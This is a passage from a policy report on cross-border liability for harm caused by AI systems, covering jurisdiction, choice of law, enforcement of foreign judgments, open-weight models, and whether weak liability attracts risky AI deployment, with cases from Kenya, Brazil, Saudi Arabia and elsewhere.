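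The third case concerns the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead in November 2021 after Facebook posts accused him of links with Tigrayan forces. Meareg sued in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group. They say Facebook's algorithm amplified hatred, and they want a $1.6 billion restitution fund. The case is linked to Kenya because moderators in Nairobi reviewed posts from the region.

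In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Kenya's High Court refused to strike out the case. The judge reasoned that acts or omissions by moderators in Kenya might have affected human rights in other countries. But the judge referred several questions to a larger bench, including how far the court's jurisdiction extends when digital decisions in one country lead to violations in another. Meta's lawyers then asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International USA.

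The rulings settled that Meta could not get these cases dismissed at the outset just by being a foreign company. They did not finally settle whether Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over Meta, and no court has yet decided whether Meta must compensate anyone. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its expected rulings in the moderators' cases, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation in November (Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). The Ethiopian case was due back in court on 12 November for a hearing on whether the claimants could add new evidence (Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

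The Ethiopian ruling would be less useful against a chatbot developer with no workers in Kenya, because the judge relied on the presence of moderators in Nairobi. Sama stopped moderating there three months after Meareg sued, so someone who sues over a later post might not have the same connection to Kenya.

### Which country's law applies

A court that accepts a case does not necessarily apply its own country's law. Pathak (2026), in *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, imagines a system trained in the United States, hosted on a Chinese platform and used by someone in India to make a deepfake that defames a French citizen. A court that hears the case has to apply some law, so Pathak goes too far in arguing that no country's law currently governs liability for the deepfake. But courts in different countries may choose different laws, and the victim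 therefore can't be sure in advance what she will have to prove.

Several national rules favour the victim. Under a 2010 statute, China applies the law of the place where the victim lives to online violations of personality rights, and usually to product liability. Japan applies the law of the victim's home to defamation and generally the law of the place of harm to other wrongs. If an American chatbot called a teacher in Osaka a thief, the teacher could therefore rely on Japanese defamation law.

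India has no code for deciding which country's law applies to a cross-border dispute. According to a commentary on the specialist website Conflict of Laws, lawyers' lack of expertise could lead courts to apply Indian law by default. A patient in India would then not have to prove the content of foreign law, but her claim would be subject to India's uncertain definition of a product.

### What the user agreed to

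In the Ethiopian case, Meta argued that Facebook's terms of service required the claimants to sue in the United States. The claimants' lawyers answered that the terms cover disputes about a person's own use of Facebook, while this case concerned violations of constitutional rights and posts by other people. The judge let the case proceed because it raised serious constitutional questions, but did not analyse the terms in detail. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how such terms would apply to an ordinary claim that a chatbot gave a user bad advice.

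An AI company can put a similar clause in its terms, or require arbitration, where private arbitrators decide the dispute instead of a court. Such a clause mainly affects people who accepted it. The woman who stopped taking her heart medicine probably accepted the terms when she opened her account. The teacher may never have used the chatbot, and the triage patient has no contract with the software provider. The clinic does have a contract, so it may have to sue the provider in a foreign court even though the patient can sue at home.

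Consumer law can override these clauses. Brazil's internet law voids standard-form clauses that don't offer Brazilian courts as an option for disputes over services provided in Brazil. Brazil's Consumer Defence Code voids clauses that make arbitration compulsory. In Japan, a clause agreed before the dispute arose generally can't force a consumer to sue abroad. But a court in the developer's country may uphold the clause and refuse to enforce the consumer's judgment because she sued in the wrong place.

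Arbitration can help a business with some bargaining power. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan and Indonesia, and their courts must generally enforce arbitration awards made in other countries. A hospital that buys a surgical robot from abroad might therefore prefer arbitration in its own city to a lawsuit in its local courts. A consumer can seldom negotiate the place of arbitration, and the fees may exceed her loss.

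### Enforcing the judgment abroad

If the developer has a bank account or customers who owe it money in the victim's country, the local court may be able to seize those assets. Otherwise, the victim has to take the judgment to a country where the developer has assets, and that country's rules determine whether the victim can collect.

| Where the developer has assets | What the holder of a foreign judgment needs |
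|---|---|
| China | A treaty or proof of reciprocity |
| India | Direct enforcement if the judgment comes from a listed "reciprocating territory"; otherwise a new lawsuit |
| Brazil | Confirmation by the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), without proof of reciprocity |
| Japan | Reciprocity, proper service and a foreign court that had jurisdiction by Japanese standards |
| Indonesia | Usually a new lawsuit, with the foreign judgment as evidence |

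China has 37 treaties relevant to enforcing foreign judgments, according to Legal 500, including ones with Brazil and Vietnam. Without a treaty, a claimant who wants a Chinese court to enforce a foreign judgment must show reciprocity, meaning roughly that the other country would enforce a Chinese one. Guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued in January 2022 recognises reciprocity if the other country's law allows its courts to enforce Chinese judgments, if the two countries have reached an understanding, or if one has given a diplomatic commitment. The claimant no longer has to find a case in which the other country enforced a Chinese judgment.

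Under this approach, a Beijing court enforced a South Korean judgment on intellectual property and a Shanghai court enforced a Singaporean money judgment, according to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law. Conflict of Laws' *List of China's Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments* (2025) contains 120 cases involving China and 26 foreign states and regions. According to Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025), a Chinese court can still refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if, for example, the foreign court lacked jurisdiction under Chinese law or the developer had no fair chance to defend itself.

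Reciprocity requirements can penalise victims for their own country's policy. Indonesian courts generally don't enforce foreign judgments, so a Japanese court would probably refuse to enforce an Indonesian one. Japanese and Chinese courts have refused to enforce each other's judgments for lack of reciprocity.

In India, the holder of a judgment from a reciprocating territory, such as Singapore or the United Kingdom, can apply directly to enforce it. Someone with a Brazilian judgment would have to file a new suit, in which the judgment has only persuasive value, according to Legal 500. IndiaCorpLaw's *Barriers to Enforcing a Foreign Judgment in India* (2026) explains that, in both cases, an Indian court can refuse a judgment that the foreign court did not give on the merits. Khanderia (2026) notes that most countries have stopped reassessing whether foreign decisions are correct, while Indian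 law still leaves room for it.

Enforcing a judgment in the developer's country can take many years. *Navigating the Boundaries of Foreign Judgments* (Sundaram, 2026) analyses a case in which India's Supreme Court refused, on 21 April 2026, to enforce an English court's 2006 summary judgment over a loan, which was given without a full trial. A victim who expects to collect in India should therefore present her full evidence to her own court, even if the developer ignores the lawsuit and she could win by default.

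Brazil's system is more predictable. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) checks a foreign judgment for things such as jurisdiction, service of process and public policy, but does not retry the case. A federal court then enforces the judgment. Japanese courts do not re-examine the merits either, but in 1997 Japan's Supreme Court refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian award.

For many victims, American law matters more than any of these rules, because so many leading developers are based in the United States. Enforcement of a foreign judgment there depends mainly on state law. California and Delaware, for example, generally enforce foreign money judgments without requiring reciprocity, if the foreign court had jurisdiction and followed fair procedures. Defamation is the main exception. The SPEECH Act, a federal statute of 2010, bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation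 judgment unless the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does, or an American court would also have found the defendant liable. The teacher in Osaka could therefore win a defamation case in Japan but be unable to collect in California.

### The Hague Judgments Convention

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body, wrote a treaty to make enforcement more uniform. Under the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), a court in one member country must enforce a qualifying judgment from another without reviewing the merits. The court can refuse only on listed grounds, such as fraud, a conflict with public policy or an agreement to sue elsewhere.

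Few of the countries discussed here can use the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention. The HCCH's list of parties includes the European Union (for every member state except Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Albania, Montenegro, Andorra and Uruguay. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified, so the treaty does not bind American courts. China, India, Brazil, Japan, Indonesia and South Korea have not signed.

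The convention also excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, so it does not cover the teacher's claim, the Indonesian woman's privacy claim over a fake nude picture or the illustrator's copyright claim. It does not cover regulators' fines either.

The convention covers physical injury, but its main rule for such cases suits AI badly. Suppose the triage clinic is in Montevideo and the software provider is in Paris. The patient wins 200,000 dollars from the provider in a Uruguayan court and asks a French court to enforce the judgment. Under the rule, the judgment qualifies if "the act or omission directly causing such harm" occurred in Uruguay, regardless of where she was injured.

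The provider would argue that its only possible wrong was inadequate testing, which happened in Paris. The claimant could reply that the direct cause of the harm was the wrong ranking the nurse saw in Montevideo. If the model ran on a French server, the provider would answer that even the ranking came from France. The rule would work better if the provider had sent an engineer to Montevideo who set up the tool incorrectly.

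The judgment could also qualify if the provider had a branch in Uruguay whose activities gave rise to the claim, though a separately incorporated subsidiary does not count as a branch. It could qualify, too, if the provider defended the case on the merits without contesting jurisdiction in time, but a well-advised company would avoid that mistake. The convention also lets countries enforce judgments under their own, more generous rules, so the patient might still succeed under ordinary French law.

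People with purely financial losses have even less to gain, because the injury rule covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property. A bank customer who loses her savings through a foreign company's faulty software would need another basis, such as a contract the company had to perform in her country.

### Local representatives, subsidiaries and deployers

A legislature can make a foreign company easier to reach by requiring it to appoint a local representative. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires this of foreign AI companies above a certain size that have no address or office in the country. The representative deals with the science ministry on safety measures and high-impact AI. If it breaches these duties, the law treats the breach as the company's own. But the Act does not make the representative pay compensation, so it does not give an injured person a local defendant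 to sue.

A 2025 ruling on platforms by Brazil's Supreme Court requires internet services operating in Brazil to maintain a representative there with full powers to answer in court, obey orders and pay penalties. Its term for these services is broad enough to include a chatbot.

Statutes can also apply directly to foreign companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users, and Brazil's data protection law covers companies that offer services to people in Brazil. This helps a victim establish which law applies, but it does not require a court in California to enforce a judgment in the victim's favor.

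An injured person could also sue the developer's local subsidiary. The subsidiary may argue that it is a separate company that only sells advertising or gives technical support. Brazilian courts have often rejected this argument from Google and Facebook, but a subsidiary with little money may still be unable to pay a large award.

The local deployer is often the most practical defendant. The triage patient can sue the clinic without any of these cross-border problems, though the clinic then faces them when it seeks recourse against the developer, as it can under Vietnam's law.

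### Suing where the developer is based

If the victim sues in the developer's home country, jurisdiction is rarely in doubt and she can enforce the judgment there. In the United States, she would also have broad access to the company's internal records and might find a lawyer who works for a share of the award. But under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, an American court can decline the case if it thinks another country's courts are more suitable.

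Two men from Norway and Sweden died after their artificial heart valves allegedly failed. Their wives and children sued Shiley, a Californian company that had made the valves in the state. In 1991 the California Supreme Court upheld an order that suspended the cases so that the families could sue at home. In return, the defendants had to accept the Scandinavian courts' jurisdiction, supply evidence and pay any final judgment.

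Similar conditions would help an AI victim. She would lose the argument about where to sue, but the developer could no longer dispute jurisdiction or refuse to pay a final judgment. She would still have to pay for a preliminary lawsuit abroad, and another judge might not impose such generous conditions.

A patient suing a Californian developer in Brazil can also use American courts to gather evidence without suing there. Section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code lets federal judges order a person or company in their district to produce documents for a foreign lawsuit. The patient could use it to request the developer's test results. The judge may refuse or narrow the request, but an order could give her access to the best evidence, which is abroad.

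The developer may respond by suing in its home court for a declaration that it owes nothing, and the two courts could then reach opposite conclusions. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) consulted the public until January 2026 on a draft convention for such parallel cases, according to Conflict of Laws' *HCCH Monthly Update December 2025* (2025).

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical settings that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. A firm in Nairobi could build a medical chatbot on a foreign model without opening an account with the developer, paying it or telling it about the project. Tran considers the foreign developer's liability in such a case unsettled. Every obstacle to a cross-border claim also becomes harder to overcome.

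The patient can't point to local subscriptions or revenue to establish jurisdiction, and the developer may only have published one file on an American website for the whole world. Her argument would be much stronger if the developer had also promoted the model to Kenyan businesses or offered a version in Swahili, since either would show that it expected people in Kenya to use the model.

The licence may disclaim liability and specify a foreign court, but it binds the firm that downloaded the model, not a patient who never accepted its terms. The patient would still have to prove that the harmful answer came from the original model rather than from the firm's later training or instructions. The developer can't supply a log of the conversation, because the model ran on the firm's computers.

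A representative would not solve these problems. Whether South Korea requires one depends on a company's size and its business in the country, and it is hard to count the users of a model that people can copy and run privately. The patient's best claim is probably against the Nairobi firm, which chose the model, offered medical advice and holds the records. If the firm has no money, she would have to sue the developer and show that its own decision to release the model, probably made in another country, was wrongful and caused her injury.

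## Whether weak liability attracts risky deployment

A developer might choose to do its riskiest work in a country where it is unlikely to have to pay injured patients. A liability haven is a country to which risky AI activity moves because those who cause harm there are less likely to pay for it. A company that moves for cheap electricity has not chosen a liability haven, even if the local courts are slow.

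A company could move model development abroad, test models on people there or sell them to users there.

Moving development abroad does little to avoid injury claims because, as Tran notes, the law of the place of harm often applies. If the triage provider moved its engineers from Seoul to Riyadh but kept selling in South Korea, a patient in Busan could still claim under Korean law. The move would mainly help if the company also moved its assets, because a Korean judgment would then be harder to collect. Copyright claims are different because the copying happens where the company trains its model. In 2025 Getty Images dropped its London claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

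Testing and selling AI systems put local people at risk. If a company moves a test from one country to another, it also changes who can sue, in which courts and for how much.

### What a company can expect to pay

A company that is deciding where to operate can estimate what an injury will cost it:

expected liability = harm × chance of a claim × chance of winning × share of the loss awarded × chance of collecting

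Each chance assumes that the victim has got past the previous step. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Strict liability, weak courts | Fault liability, strong courts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of a claim | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Chance of winning | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of the loss awarded | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of collecting | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Expected liability | $6,000 | $102,600 |

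A claimant is twice as likely to win in the country with strict liability, yet the company expects to pay about a seventeenth as much there. The country with strict liability is therefore the haven, although a comparison of the statutes alone would suggest the other one.

The legislature in the country with weak courts could not change much by rewriting the liability rule. If it switched to fault liability and victims' chance of winning halved, the company's expected liability would fall from $6,000 to $3,000. If it instead made suing easier, so that 30 percent of victims claimed, expected liability would rise to $36,000.

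Suppose an extra $50,000 test would prevent one such injury. A company that cared only about compensation would run the test before selling in the country with strong courts and skip it in the other.

The formula simplifies in several ways. Lawyers avoid cases in which they can't collect, so better enforcement would probably also produce more claims. The formula omits fines, legal costs and lost customers, as well as revenue, which often matters more. If the company expected ten such injuries a year, it would save $966,000 by operating in the country with weak courts. That saving is a poor reason to give up a market worth $40 million a year, but it could be a good reason to move a trial that earns nothing anywhere. Testing on people is therefore the activity most likely to move to countries where liability is weak.

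### Polluting factories, ships and drug trials

Economists have looked for similar movements in older industries. Under the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules push polluting production into countries with lax ones.

In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the 20 industries hit hardest, they estimated that those costs increased net imports by an amount equal to more than half of the total growth in trade.

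Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen studied the effects in Mexico of a stricter US air-quality standard for lead in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022). After the United States tightened the standard in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply and Mexican recycling plants expanded. Birth outcomes worsened within two miles of those plants compared with areas slightly farther away. This is strong evidence of a haven effect in this case because the study links the US rule to the battery exports, and the exports to harm near the plants.

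*Moving to Greener Pastures?* (2003), by Gunnar Eskeland and Ann Harrison, found much less movement. It examined foreign investment in Mexico, Venezuela, Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire and found only weak evidence that dirty industries attracted more of it. Foreign-owned plants also used energy more efficiently than local ones. These results are compatible with the research that found more movement, because pollution control is a large cost for a lead recycler and a small one for most factories. By the same reasoning, liability would influence an AI company's choice of country only if it were large compared with wages, computing and sales.

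Shipping shows how easily a company can change the law that governs it. Under a flag of convenience, an owner registers a ship in a country with which the owner may have no other connection. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping tonnage. *Flag States and Safety* (2002), by Tony Alderton and Nik Winchester, compared accident records from 1997 to 1999. Flags of convenience had a worse record overall, but they differed widely from one another. Owners also choose them for low taxes and the freedom to hire cheaper crews, so their popularity is weak evidence that liability drives the choice.

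Governments have removed much of the advantage of weak liability for oil pollution from tankers. Under a 1992 convention, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for such pollution and must have insurance if the ship carries more than 2,000 tons of oil. Member states must demand proof of insurance from tankers that enter their ports, wherever they are registered. A country that imports AI could similarly demand proof of insurance before a foreign company sells a surgical robot there.

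Clinical trials are the closest parallel to testing AI on people. In *Ethical and Scientific Implications of the Globalization of Clinical Research*, Seth Glickman and colleagues (2009) counted the large late-stage trials that the 20 biggest American drug companies were running in November 2007. Of the 509 trials, 157 took place entirely outside the United States, and 13,521 of the 24,206 trial sites were outside the country. They emphasised lower costs and faster recruitment as reasons for running trials abroad. A leading Indian hospital charged less than a tenth as much per patient as a second-tier American one. That saving is large enough to explain moving a trial even if liability were the same in both countries.

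India changed its liability rule in January 2013 to require trial sponsors to compensate participants for a wide range of injuries, including those caused by a drug's failure to work. The American National Institutes of Health halted dozens of Indian trials that year, and the government narrowed the rule in 2014. Approvals of new trials fell from about 500 in 2010 to 262 in 2012 and 107 in 2013. Much of that fall came before the new rule, and India's Supreme Court was also demanding closer scrutiny of trials. Liability probably contributed to the later part of the decline, but the size of its effect is unclear from these totals.

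The Trovan case shows how long compensation can take. Pfizer tested the antibiotic on children in Kano, Nigeria, during a meningitis epidemic in 1996. Eleven of the 200 children in the trial died, five of them after receiving Trovan. Pfizer denied that the drug had caused the deaths and settled with Kano state for $75 million in 2009.

Fear of liability can also stop a company from supplying a product. Tran describes how American firms hesitated to build nuclear power stations until a 1957 law combined strict liability with private insurance and a federal guarantee. During the Covid-19 pandemic, possible lawsuits in many countries threatened to slow the supply of vaccines. International no-fault schemes then offered compensation to injured people, including some in countries with weak courts. In both cases governments kept a route to compensation while limiting the companies' exposure.

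### Where AI companies have moved

The best recent evidence on company moves comes from Europe. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) uses interviews with the founders and executives of 71 companies in digital technology, biotechnology and clean technology. Of the companies, 55 had moved to the United States, 13 to Britain and three elsewhere.

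Founders mainly wanted customers and investment. In 11 cases, they said investors had asked them to move. They also complained about regulation, including the EU's AI Act, and some praised the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for flexible licences. Liability for injuries is not among the report's main categories of reasons.

The companies' move to the United States fits poorly with the haven thesis. American courts give claimants broad access to evidence and sometimes award punitive damages, so a company trying to minimise compensation would be unlikely to choose the United States first. All 71 companies also kept technical or research work in the EU, and in some cases the American entity was little more than a shell. A company's new legal address is therefore a poor guide to where its engineers, or the people at risk, are.

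But the sample can't settle the question. It was not representative and covered hardly any moves to countries with weak courts. The interviewers had no comparison group of similar firms that had stayed in Europe. Founders may also be more willing to tell an interviewer about investors than about avoiding lawsuits.

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) studied 4.7 million European patent applications and research spending in 33 countries. They attributed about 2 percent of the gap in research intensity between the EU and the United States to stricter regulation, a share they could not statistically distinguish from zero. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending explained far more. Between 2018 and 2022, EU applicants filed 22 to 47 more AI patents a year based on American inventions than American applicants filed based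 on European ones.

These results count against the idea that EU rules have driven away AI researchers in large numbers. They are weaker evidence about liability, because the measure of regulation is a general index of product-market rules. The comparison of AI patents also has only one year of data after the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, long before companies had to obey it.

Legal rules seem to influence investors. After the EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of EU venture deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to deals in the United States, according to the NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. The amount invested fell by 13 percent. Companies that relied on data were affected most, EU investors did not pull back significantly, and the effect later weakened. The regulation combines large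 fines with a right to compensation, so the study can't show which of them worried investors.

Companies can also change a product rather than move. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of developers at small European technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, while 60 percent had not. If a removed feature was dangerous, its removal may be what legislators wanted. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) collects reasons why organisations abandon AI systems, including "regulatory flight" from strict regions and fear of lawsuits, particularly in medicine. It identifies liability as a plausible reason but does not measure how often it is the deciding one.

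### World's iris scans

World, a project formerly called Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb and issues each person a digital identity meant to distinguish humans from AI programs online. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the project's developer, Tools for Humanity.

Worldcoin is the best-known possible example of an AI project choosing to deploy where liability is weak. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that the project had scanned the eyes of about 450,000 people during trials in 24 countries, 14 of them developing countries. Recruiters offered cash or the promise of cryptocurrency.

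In Kenya, users received tokens worth roughly $50 for being scanned. Five organisations, including the Katiba Institute, asked the High Court to stop the scans and have the data erased. The court ruled largely in their favour on 5 May 2025 (*Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation*, 2025). The judge found that the project had no proper assessment of privacy risks, that some of the companies involved had never registered and that the payments undermined people's consent. The companies had also continued processing data after Kenya's data protection commissioner told them in June 2022 to restrict it.

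The companies included firms based in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. They objected that they had not been properly served with the court papers abroad. The judge rejected this because they had agents and lawyers in Kenya and had taken part in the case for months before objecting. Being based offshore therefore gave the companies little protection once they had staff scanning eyes in Nairobi.

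The court banned further unlawful collection and gave the companies seven days to erase the data. The regulator confirmed the erasure on 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ iris data after High Court ruling* (2026). The organisations had sought orders rather than damages, and the people whose eyes the Orb had scanned received no compensation from the case. By the liability formula, the companies paid nothing, although they had to erase the data and stop the unlawful collection.

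Brazil and Indonesia acted through regulators. Brazil's data protection authority banned World from paying people for scans from 25 January 2025, about ten weeks after the service launched there, because it thought money could distort consent. In May 2025 Indonesia's communications ministry suspended the service over suspicious activity and problems with its registration. Neither regulator ordered compensation for the people scanned.

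Weak liability probably does not explain where World operated. A payment of $50 attracts far more people in Nairobi than in Zurich, so a project that needs millions of users quickly has a reason to start where incomes are low. World also operated in Germany, Spain and Portugal, where data protection fines are among the highest anywhere. It did withhold its token from Americans when it launched in 2023, citing uncertain rules on cryptocurrency. This shows that legal risk can affect a launch, but the risk came from financial regulation rather than injury claims.

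Kenyan law was also demanding on paper, requiring World to register, carry out a risk assessment and obtain valid consent. The regulator had intervened before the main launch, but the companies could exploit the delay between its first directive and an order that stopped them. A country with good statutes can therefore be a haven for a year or two, which is long enough to finish a trial.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

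A Saudi proposal looks more like a liability haven at first sight, because foreign law would govern some data centres in the country. The Saudi communications regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, consulted on the draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025 (CST (2025)). The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026).

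Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the draft law's three hub models. In a private hub, a foreign government would run its own systems under its own law. In an extended hub, a company would serve itself or its subscribers under the law of a country that has a treaty with Saudi Arabia. In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would host customers' material under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government has approved.

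The virtual hub matters most for liability. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* reports that the draft would place customers' software and data under the "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of the designated country's courts and authorities. But the provider could designate only a country where the customer has its home or is incorporated.

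That limit makes the scheme less useful for avoiding liability. If a Brazilian bank ran its credit model in a Riyadh hub, Brazilian law would still apply to the model, and a rejected borrower in São Paulo would keep her claim. The bank could not simply choose the law of a more lenient country.

Suppose a medical chatbot company incorporates in an approved country with lenient rules, runs its model in a virtual hub, and its chatbot advises a patient in Jeddah to stop taking his heart medicine. The company might argue that, under a clause in the Saudi draft law, only the foreign courts can hear his claim. He could reply that the clause covers hosting the model, not the advice he received in Jeddah. Legislators should settle this in the text. The draft lets Saudi authorities intervene if they reasonably consider that the hosting could harm the kingdom or another state, but intervening would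 not compensate the patient.

Foreign governments would also have immunities in private hubs, though their extent would depend on each treaty. Someone harmed by a system that a foreign government ran there might therefore have to sue in that government's own courts.

Companies have other reasons to use these hubs. Many countries restrict the export of personal data, and a hub under the customer's own law could help a company comply. Clyde & Co also mention lower costs and shorter delays when computers are nearer to users. Saudi Arabia offers AI companies computing capacity, capital and market access, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

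Amazon planned its expansion in Saudi Arabia while the hub law was still a draft, so the law's unusual liability clause can't have been essential to those plans. Its cloud business planned to open its first Saudi region in December 2026 and to work with Humain, a state-owned company, to supply up to 50 megawatts of capacity in an AI zone by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

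### Testing zones

Governments also attract companies with testing zones and sandboxes, which mostly relax rules on permits and fines. The EU's AI Act spares participants fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, but leaves them liable for damage to others. South Korea's regional testing zones require companies to carry insurance and, if a test injures someone, to prove that they were not at fault. Brazil's bill would also preserve claims for damage, and Russia requires insurance for AI tests.

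Dubai's 2023 law on self-driving vehicles requires operators to compensate people their vehicles harm. Robotaxi companies may expand in the Gulf because of quick permits, wide roads and government support, so their arrival doesn't show that they are escaping liability.

A zone can still weaken a victim's position even if its rules never mention compensation. Suppose the ordinary rules require a delivery robot to have two independent braking systems, and a zone lets a company test robots with one. If a robot fails to stop and breaks a pedestrian's leg, she can't rely on a breach of the ordinary rule, because it did not apply. In a country with fault liability, she would have to persuade the judge that using one braking system was careless even though the regulator had approved it.

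A government could fix this by attaching strict liability and compulsory insurance to each exemption. Tran notes that spending public money on no-fault compensation is easier to justify when the state is closely involved in the risky activity, as it is in a sandbox. But if taxpayers covered every claim, the company would have less reason to test its brakes before the trial.

### The case for the haven thesis

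People who earn the least are the most exposed to cheap testing, because courts usually base compensation for lost earnings on what the victim earned. The same hand injury might produce a claim of $1 million for an engineer in California and $40,000 for a farm worker in Kenya, even before accounting for obstacles in court. A company that compares only expected payments will therefore prefer to test on the farm worker.

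Weak liability can also lead to weaker safeguards even if no company moves. A developer could release the same chatbot everywhere but pay for careful safety testing only in the languages of countries where people sue. Companies can switch safeguards on country by country, as X promised to do in January 2026 when it said it would block sexualised images of real people where they were illegal. Studies of relocation would not detect this, because the company sells in the same places as before.

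Tran adds that AI failures may start in countries with little capacity to supervise AI and spread abroad, in which case a haven would also harm its neighbours.

There is still little direct evidence that weak liability attracts risky deployment. Pathak argues that divergent liability rules encourage regulatory arbitrage, or choosing a country for its lenient rules, but offers no data on companies' choices. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, also treats arbitrage as a risk, drawing on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. These comparisons make AI havens plausible, but they do not show that any exist.

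Companies warn that strict rules will drive AI elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports such a warning from OpenAI and argues against weakening safety rules in response. A company that wants lighter rules has a reason to exaggerate how readily it would leave, so its warnings are weaker evidence than actual relocations.

Researchers could run a better test in Vietnam, where a strict rule for deployers has covered AI used in surgery but not triage software since August 2026. They could record which products foreign companies sell to Vietnamese hospitals, and with what safeguards, before and after that date. If sales of surgical systems fell while sales of triage tools kept growing, and Indonesia showed no such gap, liability would be a likely cause. Researchers would also have to rule out the costs of the law's other duties for high-risk systems as the cause.

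### Light rules as a development choice

A country may also have good reasons to want light liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* argues that innovative technologies have often been shielded from some lawsuits, citing vaccines, rocket launches, social media and most software. Some of these protections came with provisions for injured people. Those harmed by Covid vaccines could apply to compensation schemes, and American launch companies must generally insure against third-party claims.

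The argument is stronger where the alternative to AI is no service at all. Suppose a rural district has one doctor for 20,000 people, and a triage tool would miss 2 heart attacks in 100. At a well-staffed clinic, experienced nurses might catch most of the heart attacks the tool misses. In the district, many patients would otherwise see nobody. If strict liability kept the provider away, patients whose heart attacks the tool would have caught would suffer. A legislature that chose fault liability there would be making a reasonable tradeoff, much as China's Supreme People's Court did when it declined to burden a young industry.

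This argument supports light liability rules, but not weak enforcement. Under a fault-based rule that courts enforce, a patient can still recover damages from a provider that ignored twelve reports of missed heart attacks. If her case would take nine years and cost more than her house, she can't recover damages even from that provider, and no legislature has weighed the benefits of leaving her without compensation.

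The defence is also stronger for sales than for tests. The district's patients bear the tool's risks but also benefit from it. People who let a company scan their eyes or test an experimental model on them may bear the risks while customers elsewhere get the finished product. A government could therefore keep ordinary fault liability for approved tools but require every company that tests on people to pay for injuries without proof of fault and to have insurance before the first test. The cost would be modest if the tests were safe, and a company that could not find an insurer would have to explain why.

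## Whether national rules are converging, and the effect on safety norms

Countries are adopting similar ways of classifying AI systems and similar safety duties for companies, but their rules on who compensates a victim still differ widely. If national rules became more alike, a company looking for weak liability would have fewer countries to choose from.

The number of AI laws is a poor measure of whether national rules are converging or how that affects safety norms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts the AI-related laws that G20 countries passed from 2016 to 2025. The United States passed 25, South Korea 17, Japan ten, Brazil three, and China and India one each. China's figure is probably low because ministries and courts, not the legislature, have written most of its AI rules. South Korea's figure includes the AI Basic Act, which gives victims no claim for compensation. *Comparing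 Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes a common taxonomy for comparing regulations and applies it to China and Brazil, among others. Liability rules can be compared in the same way, one feature at a time.

### Where the rules agree and differ

The countries compared here agree most on legal personality, since none of them treats an AI system as a legal person. In *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, Sun and Yusufu (2026) suggest exploring a "limited legal personality" that would let AI systems bear procedural responsibilities while people remain ultimately accountable. The triage patient could then perhaps name the software as a defendant, but it would have no money to pay her unless the law required someone to provide it. Compulsory insurance for the provider would help her more directly.

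Many countries also sort AI systems by risk. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) surveyed eight jurisdictions, including China, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. It found that general AI laws usually place the strictest duties on the riskiest systems but differ on which systems those are. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes emergency patient triage as high-risk, while Vietnam's list leaves it out. A high-risk label can make a hospital strictly liable in Vietnam, whereas South Korea's "high-impact" label brings only safety duties.

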